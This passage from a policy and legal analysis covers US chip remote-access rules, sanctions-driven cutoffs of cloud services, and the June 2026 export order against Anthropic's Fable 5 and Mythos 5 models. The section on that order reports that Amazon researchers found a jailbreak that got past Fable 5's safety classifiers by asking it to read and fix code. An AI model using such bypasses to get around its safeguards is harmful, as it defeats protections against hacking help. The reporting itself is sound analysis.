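Operators from most other countries could apply only for a national authorization, which covered one host country at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources* explains that without one, their chips counted against the host country's quota. For most countries, the quota was about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. A Malaysian company without an authorization would have competed with others for Malaysia's quota, while a company with a universal authorization could have built in Malaysia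 without using any of it.

Chip companies objected that the rule would drive customers to foreign competitors, although their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), accepted that export controls are an important tool for national security. American allies protested too. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

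The same day, the bureau warned that a company supplying chips to a cloud provider might need a license if the supplier knew the chips would be used to train models for Chinese weapons programs or military intelligence. The controls still did not cover ordinary commercial rentals to Chinese companies.

### The House bill and the guidance of May 2026

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would extend the main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to foreigners' use of controlled items over a network. It would let the Commerce Department regulate the rental of computing power without having to show that an export had occurred.

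The vote showed broad support for restricting rentals. But opponents of later rules could also cite it to argue that if Congress needed a new law to cover remote access, the department may not have had that power already.

The Bureau of Industry and Security meanwhile added checks on remote users to individual licenses. In January 2026 it began to consider applications to sell some advanced chips to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the buyer had to screen its customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. According to the bureau, applicants also had to name any remote users who were from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent companies were headquartered there.

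On May 31, 2026, the bureau issued guidance on the headquarters rule of 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement to a different section of the regulations, and companies asked whether it still applied once the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports. The bureau answered that the requirement had stayed in force throughout, according to another firm, Greenberg Traurig, in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries even outside the listed countries. The guidance created no new duty and did not affect rentals.

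### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed most of that gap in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a license to supply chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the center will give a company from a listed country a "significant" amount of computing power. It does not define renting computing power as an export.

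The threshold for a significant amount of computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100 chips, or about 330 of the newer B200.

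DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours. The same training would take about five months on 750 H100 chips. A customer below the threshold can therefore still train a model that was impressive in 2024, but cannot keep up with developers who use tens of thousands of newer chips. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have let buyers outside the listed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year.

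An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing work between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to linked data centers, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole.

**Whose headquarters count**   The test is the same as in 2023, but it now applies to the customer as well as the buyer. It covers computing power supplied directly or indirectly, so placing a reseller between the customer and the data center does not avoid the test. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network.

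The exporter or reseller needs the license when chips are on their way to a data center. If the data center takes on the Chinese customer later, whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, needs one, even though the chips stay where they are. The 2018 statute makes this possible by defining an in-country transfer as a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country. The license requirement for later customers comes closest to regulating the rental itself, and it would probably be the easiest part of the rule to challenge as exceeding the bureau's powers.

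A company can still be liable if it avoids asking who its customer is. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate disregard of the facts. Under the rule, exporters and data centers are expected to investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly.

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. A data center that already supplied significant computing power to such customers has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The bureau reviews applications case by case, so a license is possible. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

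Sending advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand) now requires a license, whoever the data center's customers are, because the bureau thinks chips sent there are especially likely to be diverted. Chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, are exempt if the supplier files reports. These reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

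The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In June 2026, before the repeal, the government found another way to apply export controls to a model.

### A Malaysian data center with a Chinese customer

Suppose a company based in Kuala Lumpur wants to buy 2,000 H100 chips for its data center in Johor. It plans to rent them all to a company in Singapore whose parent is an AI developer in Beijing. The rule applies as follows:

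1. **The chips.** A Taiwanese factory made them, but with American technology, so American export rules apply to them in Johor.
2. **The customer.** The Singapore company has its headquarters in Singapore, but its ultimate parent's are in Beijing, so it counts as a customer from a listed country.
3. **The amount.** The chips have a combined TPP of about 31.6 million, more than two and a half times the threshold.
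4. **The purpose.** The customer wants to train a general AI model, so the exemption for recommender systems does not apply.
5. **The license.** The supplier needs a license because of the customer. It would also need one if every customer were Malaysian, because the chips are going to Malaysia.

If the operator rented this customer only 500 of the chips, their combined TPP would be about 7.9 million, below the threshold. The supplier would then need a license only because of the destination. But if the operator also rented the customer another 500 chips in a linked data center in Indonesia, the total TPP would be about 15.8 million and the first requirement would apply again.

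The operator might instead have bought the chips in 2025 for a local bank. If the Chinese-owned company replaced the bank in January 2027, the operator would need a license before starting the service. If the company was using the chips before the rule appeared, the operator would have until February 17.

An operator that could not get a license would have to reduce the service below the threshold or end it. The United States has no power to send officials into the data center or seize the servers, and a fine may be hard to collect if the operator has no American assets. But it can stop the operator from buying more chips and can put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign companies. This is a serious threat to a data center that needs new chips, because AI chips go out of date quickly, though it is a weaker one to a shell company that plans to close once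 its customer finishes training a model.

### The same data center with an American operator

If the operator in Johor is a company based in Seattle, or its Malaysian subsidiary, it can bring in the chips without the new license for Malaysia, provided the supplier files the reports. But the same limit on serving Chinese-owned customers applies, because that part of the rule covers data centers "wherever located".

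| | Malaysian operator | American operator |
|---|---|---|
| New license to bring chips to Malaysia | Needed | Not needed if the supplier files reports |
| License to rent 2,000 H100 chips to the Singapore company | Needed | Needed |
| American pressure if the operator disobeys | Mainly loss of future chips | Fines and criminal charges in the United States as well |
| Ending the service | The operator must cooperate from Malaysia | The parent can order it from Seattle |

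The United States can enforce the rule much more easily against the Seattle company. A deliberate violation of the 2018 statute can bring up to 20 years in prison, and American courts have jurisdiction over the company's managers and money. Its engineers can also close the customer's account remotely, just as Microsoft's engineers could retrieve the mailbox in Dublin.

The November rule would apparently not apply if the American operator moved the customer's work to a data center in Virginia. The rule covers exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, and chips that stay in Virginia involve none of these. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify that customer, and the House bill was written to let the department regulate such access to chips directly. The bureau's rule is therefore stricter about the Chinese customer's use of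 chips in Johor than in Virginia, although the government can more easily watch an American provider at home.

### Hidden owners and enforcement

An operator can usually see who pays the bill and how many chips a customer uses. But it may not know who controls a newly formed company in Singapore, especially if nominees hold the shares. A developer can also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Training one large model across distant sites is difficult, and if the developer connects the sites closely enough, they might count as linked. But separate sites can easily run copies of a finished model for users, and the bureau wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them.

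Two recent cases involve intermediaries between the chip seller and a suspected Chinese user. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of deals worth $12 billion between Megaspeed and Nvidia. In Johor, Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

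The cases pose different problems for the government. If Megaspeed sent chips to China, it broke existing rules, and the November rule adds little except scrutiny. In the reported Speedmatrix arrangement, the chips stayed in Malaysia and only the computing went to a Chinese company. The November rule covers this, but the exporter has to learn that Alibaba is the user before it knows that it needs a license. It cannot learn this from the location of YTL's headquarters or the address of the building.

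The bureau has few people to check such arrangements. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. An officer can count the servers in a building, but that does not show who is using them from abroad. The government therefore depends on operators to screen their customers, and an operator that does this well may lose business to one that doesn't.

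No evidence yet shows whether the rule reduces Chinese companies' access to computing. Operators with existing customers have until February to obtain licenses, and the bureau could still change the threshold after the comment period.

### Objections from industry and host states

The Bureau of Industry and Security used its powers under the 2018 statute to issue the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan they had never seen this before.

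The law firm Morrison Foerster encourages companies to comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked data centers. It also disputes what the bureau wrote about the legal status of earlier projects that Chinese companies used remotely. The bureau had advised since 2009 that providing computing power was not subject to its rules, so a company that relied on this advice has a fair complaint if officials now treat its past rentals as violations.

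The government calls the new control "a logical extension" of the old ones. If a Chinese company may not buy 2,000 chips in Malaysia without a license, it makes little sense to let it rent the same chips to train the same model. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, also backed the rule as a way to close loopholes that China had used for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The argument is strong for large-scale training but weaker for ordinary commercial computing, though the exemption for recommender systems and the case-by-case review partly address that weakness.

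Host states have more to lose from the controls. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (CNA, 2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, and that analysts warn closer scrutiny of chips could slow the sector's growth. Singapore is studying how the new US rules affect its own data centers (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026).

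Malaysia responded very differently than the European Community had in 1982. It told data centers to comply and began preparing an advisory about companies on American blacklists. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips, which gives host states a reason to cooperate. Even if Malaysia passed a blocking law, it could not make Nvidia sell the next generation of chips to local operators.

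The exemption for American companies is harder to defend than the limit on Chinese customers. A Malaysian operator with only Malaysian customers needs a license for new chips, but an American competitor in Malaysia does not. American companies are easier to investigate and punish, which is a legitimate reason for some difference in treatment, but the exemption could also win them customers. Rubio's cable opposing Europe's sovereignty rules followed a week later.

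## Orders to cut off a service, 2019 to 2026

Besides disclosure, European governments worry that a ministry running on American software could lose it if the US government ordered the supplier to stop providing it. The laws that allow such orders predate the chip controls, and sanctions laws are the most widely used.

### Sanctions as conduct orders

Sanctions bar a state's own people and companies from dealing with a listed person, company or government. American sanctions generally bind US citizens and permanent residents, companies formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. They apply to a company wherever it acts, so an American cloud company must stop serving a listed customer in Caracas even if the customer's account is on a server in São Paulo. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the sanctions and can license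 exceptions.

A production order names a company and an account, and the company can ask a judge to quash it. Sanctions usually name the people a company must avoid, and each company must work out which of its customers that covers. Companies tend to read sanctions broadly, because serving a prohibited customer risks heavy penalties, while cutting off too many customers loses only some sales.

In October 2019 Adobe, the American maker of Photoshop, told its Venezuelan users that it would deactivate every account in the country to comply with Executive Order 13884. President Trump had issued the order that August, barring Americans from dealing with the Venezuelan government without a license. The law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration Imposes Broad Sanctions on the Government of Venezuela* described the measure as "not a full embargo", but Adobe told users that it prohibited almost all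 transactions between American companies and people in Venezuela. According to Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019), paying customers would not get a refund. Photoshop runs on the customer's own computer but regularly checks with Adobe that the subscription is valid, so even customers with no link to the government could lose the use of it.

Later that month Adobe announced that it had obtained a license to provide all its Digital Media products in Venezuela. It restored the service under that license, promising to reactivate the subscriptions it had ended and add 90 free days. Engadget (2019) noted the earlier debate over whether Adobe had interpreted too broadly an order aimed at the government. The license did not resolve whether Adobe had needed one.

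### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, because of the court's investigations of Israelis and Americans. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June that the company had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. Smith's statement and the press report can both be true, because the report concerned only that official's account. The public still doesn't know whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators disabled the account, or what Microsoft would have done if the court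 had refused.

The case is evidence that sanctions on one person can affect his employer's relationship with its software supplier. It is often cited as proof that Washington can take an international institution offline, but it does not establish that. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office programs with OpenDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

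### Nayara and the European Union

On July 18, 2025, the European Union put Nayara Energy on its sanctions list. Nayara is an Indian company, about 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, that runs a large refinery in Gujarat. A few days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. It complained that it had lost access to its own data even though it had fully paid for its licenses, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month and said it was talking with the EU about continuing them.

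The EU is home to neither Microsoft nor Nayara, but its sanctions bind companies formed in a member state and cover any business done at least partly in the EU, where Microsoft has large subsidiaries and many customers. Microsoft did not publish its legal reasoning, so it is unclear whether EU law required the suspension or the company was being cautious, as Adobe may have been. In either case, the sanctions interrupted a service in a third country. An operator's home state has the strongest power to do this, but a state where it does a lot of business can do it too.

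### The order of June 12, 2026

Sanctions target customers. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to withhold a product from every foreigner in the world.

The product was a pair of AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the American developer Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released both on June 9, and they used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organizations could use it, to find and fix weaknesses in software.

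Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told senior officials about it, including the Treasury secretary, according to Gizmodo. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

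A foreign person, in this sense, is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, and any organization not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check this while people were using the models. Users sign up with an email address, and they can disguise their location with cheap software, as the R Street Institute pointed out. Even knowing their location would not have been enough, because a French engineer in San Francisco on a work visa was a foreign person, while a French colleague with permanent residency was not. Anthropic's own foreign staff were covered too. That evening the company disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

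The order applied regardless of where the servers were. A user in Munich lost Fable 5 whether the server handling her requests was in Virginia or in Frankfurt, and an American in Ohio lost it too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their cloud services, and it disappeared from those services too, although Lutnick had written only to Anthropic and the data centers kept running. A German court or police force could have seized servers, but it could not have made Anthropic restore the service without exposing the company to prosecution in the United States.

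After the order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). If the company can sort its users by nationality, a similar order would spare Americans. Such an order would be less disruptive, but possibly also easier for a government to issue, since its own voters would not notice.

### Partial release and withdrawal

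Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 26 Lutnick allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that these included more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The permission also covered the organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that before granting permission, the department assessed "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach someone who should not have it.

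The version with fewer safeguards was restored first because the government knew who would use it. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Anthropic's partners abroad were still waiting, and Axios noted that the loss had weakened the cyber defenses of American allies.

Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future models, and report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing. The firm had represented a customer that sued over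 the order, but its description of the letter matches other accounts.

Anthropic got its product back within three weeks, and the government obtained commitments it might not have been able to impose by an ordinary rule. The June 2 executive order on AI security had set up voluntary pre-release testing and stated that it created no mandatory licensing. After June 12, a developer deciding whether to volunteer had to consider what might happen if it refused.

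### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick's first letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The fullest public defense came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts his account with Anthropic's. Sacks said that a credible partner of both the administration and Anthropic had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He saw the export control as a last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety. An unnamed official likewise blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Semafor adds that officials were worried about Mythos partners with links to China, reportedly including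 a South Korean telecoms company.

There is a serious argument for this. Anthropic itself considered Mythos 5 too capable at finding and exploiting software flaws to offer to the public, and Fable 5 was the same model behind filters. If the filters failed, hundreds of millions of people could use the unfiltered model. An official who learned of one bypass could not know on a Friday afternoon whether a worse one would follow.

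Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the facts. The company said it had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

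Anthropic's later tests supported its account of this bypass. Every model it tried, including a small and much weaker one, could reproduce the only working attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing center agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often.

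The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous the reported technique was. It is weaker evidence on whether a short pause was reasonable before anyone had done those tests. It is harder for the government to explain why it left alone rival models that could do the same thing. Critics connected this with an older dispute, which is a reason for suspicion but does not prove motive. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the two were still in court.

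### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick's order was an *is-informed letter*, which the Commerce Department uses to impose an export license requirement on a single company. The letter is private and takes effect when the company receives it, after which the company must get a license or stop the exports described in the letter. Export rules normally apply to everyone and appear in the government's official journal, often after public comment.

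The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and the letters have often preceded public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Nvidia received some in 2025. Those letters concerned physical goods and a known destination. The letter to Anthropic covered a running service, and it applied everywhere outside the United States and to foreigners inside the country.

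Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. The first was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 export-control statute. In the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, this provision directs the commerce secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". That wording fits an is-informed letter well, but the power covers only technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period.

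On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The department could answer that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for comments. It could also cite its 2018 request for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. But a request for comments on a whole field is a weak basis for controlling two products that had been on the market for three days.

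The second ground was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military intelligence in certain countries. These include China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The letter covered Canadians and Germans, although Canada and Germany are not among those countries.

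The government's best answer is that a user who appears to be in Toronto may work for Chinese military intelligence, and Anthropic could not tell. That uncertainty made the company shut out Americans, and it would also have made a list of forbidden countries easy to evade. However, the order did not address the risk that an American would forward the model's answers to Beijing. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau some factual basis for seeing a risk, but knows of no precedent for responding with a license requirement for every foreigner.

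Under the same regulation, officials presume that they will refuse license applications, so Anthropic had little chance of obtaining a license through the procedure in the letter. Access returned without one because Lutnick narrowed and then withdrew the requirement.

### Deemed exports

The order could cover foreigners inside the United States because of a rule on *deemed exports*. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip company in Texas shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats the company as having exported the design to India. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens, permanent residents, or certain protected people such as refugees, according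 to the bureau's *Deemed Exports*.

A parallel rule covers releases abroad. If the Texas company's German subsidiary shows the design to the Indian engineer in Munich, that is a deemed reexport to India. In all these cases, how the law applies depends on who receives the information, regardless of where the file is stored.

### Does an answer to a prompt export anything?

A programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find mistakes in some code. A server runs the model on her request and sends back a few paragraphs of text. An export rule applies only if something controlled has been released to her or sent across the border. The controlled item could be the model's weights, the use of the model, or the text.

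The weights are the easiest to classify but the least helpful to the government. Rozenshtein, an American law professor, calls them the actual technology, but they stay on the servers when someone asks a question. A control on the weights would therefore not affect the programmer in Toronto, but it would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

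Lutnick's letter restricted use of the model, but the Commerce Department's past advice on remote computing weighs against that restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told one provider that it did not have to ask customers for their nationality. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), the bureau found in a second opinion, from 2011, that cloud companies needed no deemed-export licenses for foreign administrators who maintained their systems. The House bill on remote access also counts against the restriction.

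Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites the bureau's 2016 explanation that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. It adds that the rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can work backward from it to the source code. That exclusion covers only releases to foreigners inside the United States, so sending object code abroad can still be an export.

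The government can reply that this old advice confuses form with substance. The Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* argued years earlier that a foreigner who runs a program such as Photoshop on an American server gets the same use from it as if she had installed it at home. Using an AI model remotely is even closer to having a copy, because a rival can reproduce much of the model's ability by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of this practice, called distillation. But distillation takes a great many questions and the programmer in Toronto asked one, so the argument supports limits on suspicious bulk use better than it supports a ban on all foreigners.

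The government's best case rests on the text of the answer, which does cross the border. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and American rules already control some tools for breaking into computers. If Fable 5 sent a foreigner instructions for building one of these tools, that answer could be an export of technology, whatever the status of the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software in such remote use, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

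This theory, however, would require a license only for dangerous answers, not for a contract summary or a corrected line of code. The letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help to build. Rozenshtein explains that to justify such a broad restriction, the government would have to show that the filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. That question depends on the disputed jailbreak, and the public evidence suggests the bypass was too minor to support a worldwide ban on this ground.

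Sanctions law can forbid services directly, and OFAC already restricts some cloud services to Russia. The bureau warned cloud companies years ago that OFAC could limit what the export rules did not. But sanctions need a target, such as a listed person or a hostile country, so they can't be applied to all foreigners. The sanctions statute also protects the free exchange of "informational materials" such as books and films. Harvard Law Review describes this as a limit that the export rules lack, but § 4817 forbids the commerce secretary to control technology that falls under the same exception. Nobody has tested whether a model or its answers qualify.

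On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington over the loss of Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion said the order exceeded the 2018 statute, among other laws. Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court did not decide whether the statute allowed the order. Anthropic itself chose to negotiate. The November chip rule avoided the question by attaching the license to the hardware, an approach that would not work for a model running on servers in the United States.

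### The "kill switch" argument

The order had lasted 18 days, but many European politicians saw it as evidence of a lasting risk. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said it showed that the United States holds "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and is willing to use it. Aura Salla, from the Parliament's largest group, warned against building on access that could be "switched off overnight by a foreign government". Asian technology companies used the interruption to advertise their own models.

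On July 16 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable with replies to such criticism. Reuters obtained the cable, and The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* reprinted it. The cable called the talk of a kill switch exaggerated and said "There is no government 'magic button.'" It distinguished such a switch from pausing "narrow uses" of a powerful new technology or testing it for 30 days before release. It did not mention Anthropic or the June order. It also told diplomats to promote American AI as the best available and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of money.

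The cable is right that no official in Washington can turn off a model directly. Anthropic's engineers did it, and they could have refused and gone to court. But the company had 90 minutes and faced criminal penalties, so the difference was hard to see for a customer in Munich. The June order also covered every use by every foreigner, not just "narrow uses". The critics exaggerate when they speak of essential technologies in general. The order affected two models that had been available for three days, and customers could switch to others, including Anthropic's own. A similar order against a cloud platform that runs a country's hospitals would do far more damage, and would probably meet far more resistance from the company and its American customers.

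A year before the European complaint, the EU's own sanctions had led Microsoft to cut off the email of a refinery in India, whose government rejects sanctions that the United Nations has not approved.

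## What governments can require of computing run abroad, as of December 2026

The June 2026 order took effect within hours because Anthropic was an American company with much to lose in the United States. A government that wants similar power over other AI systems needs a company it can give orders to. That company is often the data center operator, since many AI developers rent their chips.

### Who operates AI computing

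Governments can mean different things when they talk about having their own AI computing. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes between how much of the computing is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. The paper surveys nine American, Chinese and European cloud companies that together have about 70% of the world market.

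The nine companies had 225 clusters of linked data centers, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, 132 had AI chips, and those 132 were in only 33 countries. The United States had 26 of the clusters with AI chips, China 22 and the European Union 27. Nine of the 33 countries had only chips suited to running models, not training them. If a country counts as sovereign only when its own companies run data centers on its own soil, the United States, China and a few European countries qualify. Chip supply is even more concentrated, because most of the chips came from Nvidia.

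The survey counted clusters regardless of size and left out smaller local companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, measures computing power instead. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. These figures include chips inside the United States but not computing that Chinese companies rent from others.

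In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) gathered public information on 775 built or planned data center projects, all outside the United States and worth $360 billion.

| Operator of the non-US project | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
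| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

By one estimate that Richardson and colleagues use, 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the rest, the US government could issue orders about roughly 76% of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). Using the figure for AI projects instead gives 80%.

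Both results are rough because they use investment as a stand-in for computing power, and the data ends in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects. The true share may be lower, since public information about Chinese data centers is limited. It could also be higher, since the calculation treats every unidentified operator as non-American. Among projects with a known operator, American companies ran about 75% by value, and using that figure would raise the total to almost 90%. The evidence supports "most of the world's computing" much better than any particular percentage.

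### What the CLOUD Act covers

The CLOUD Act can apply to a company that rents AI chips to anyone who pays, because it covers "processing services" offered to the public (GovInfo). A developer that trains a model on its own chips for its own use offers no such service. A data center built for a single tenant under a negotiated contract is a harder case, because its operator could argue that it doesn't serve the public.

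If the Act applies, the records that the operator must produce probably include how many chips the customer used and when.

It is less certain that US prosecutors can demand stored model weights. The Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act amended, covers material that a customer sends to a processing service and material that the service creates by processing it. A computer produces weights by processing a customer's training data, so they arguably qualify. The counterargument is that the Act concerns the contents of communications, and a file of numbers that no person wrote or sent is arguably not a communication. Courts have not settled this. If weights fell outside the Act, prosecutors could still try to obtain them with an ordinary subpoena for material under the company's control, as they did with bank records.

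The Act is a way to collect evidence for criminal cases. A prosecutor who suspects that a foreign developer stole an American company's weights could obtain a warrant for the copy in Abu Dhabi by showing probable cause, but an official could not get one merely out of worry that the developer's next model will be dangerous. The warrant produces only a copy, so the customer keeps the original and can go on training. The Act does not let anyone stop, slow or inspect the training run.

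### Six orders to one operator

Suppose a cloud company in Seattle owns a subsidiary in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that runs 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Abu Dhabi. It rents all of them to an AI developer in Bengaluru, India, that has no Chinese owners. Engineers in Seattle can manage the machines remotely. The US government wants the company to name the customer, hand over the customer's model weights, report large training runs, end the service, admit inspectors and, if necessary, defy the Emirati authorities.

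The customer's name is the easiest information for the US government to get from a cloud provider. In a criminal investigation, a subpoena is enough to get a subscriber's basic details, and the Commerce Department can demand records about controlled exports. A US provider already has the name in its billing records, and a judge can fine the company until it hands the name over. But the government has to ask for it, because the 2024 proposal to require providers to identify their foreign customers never became a rule.

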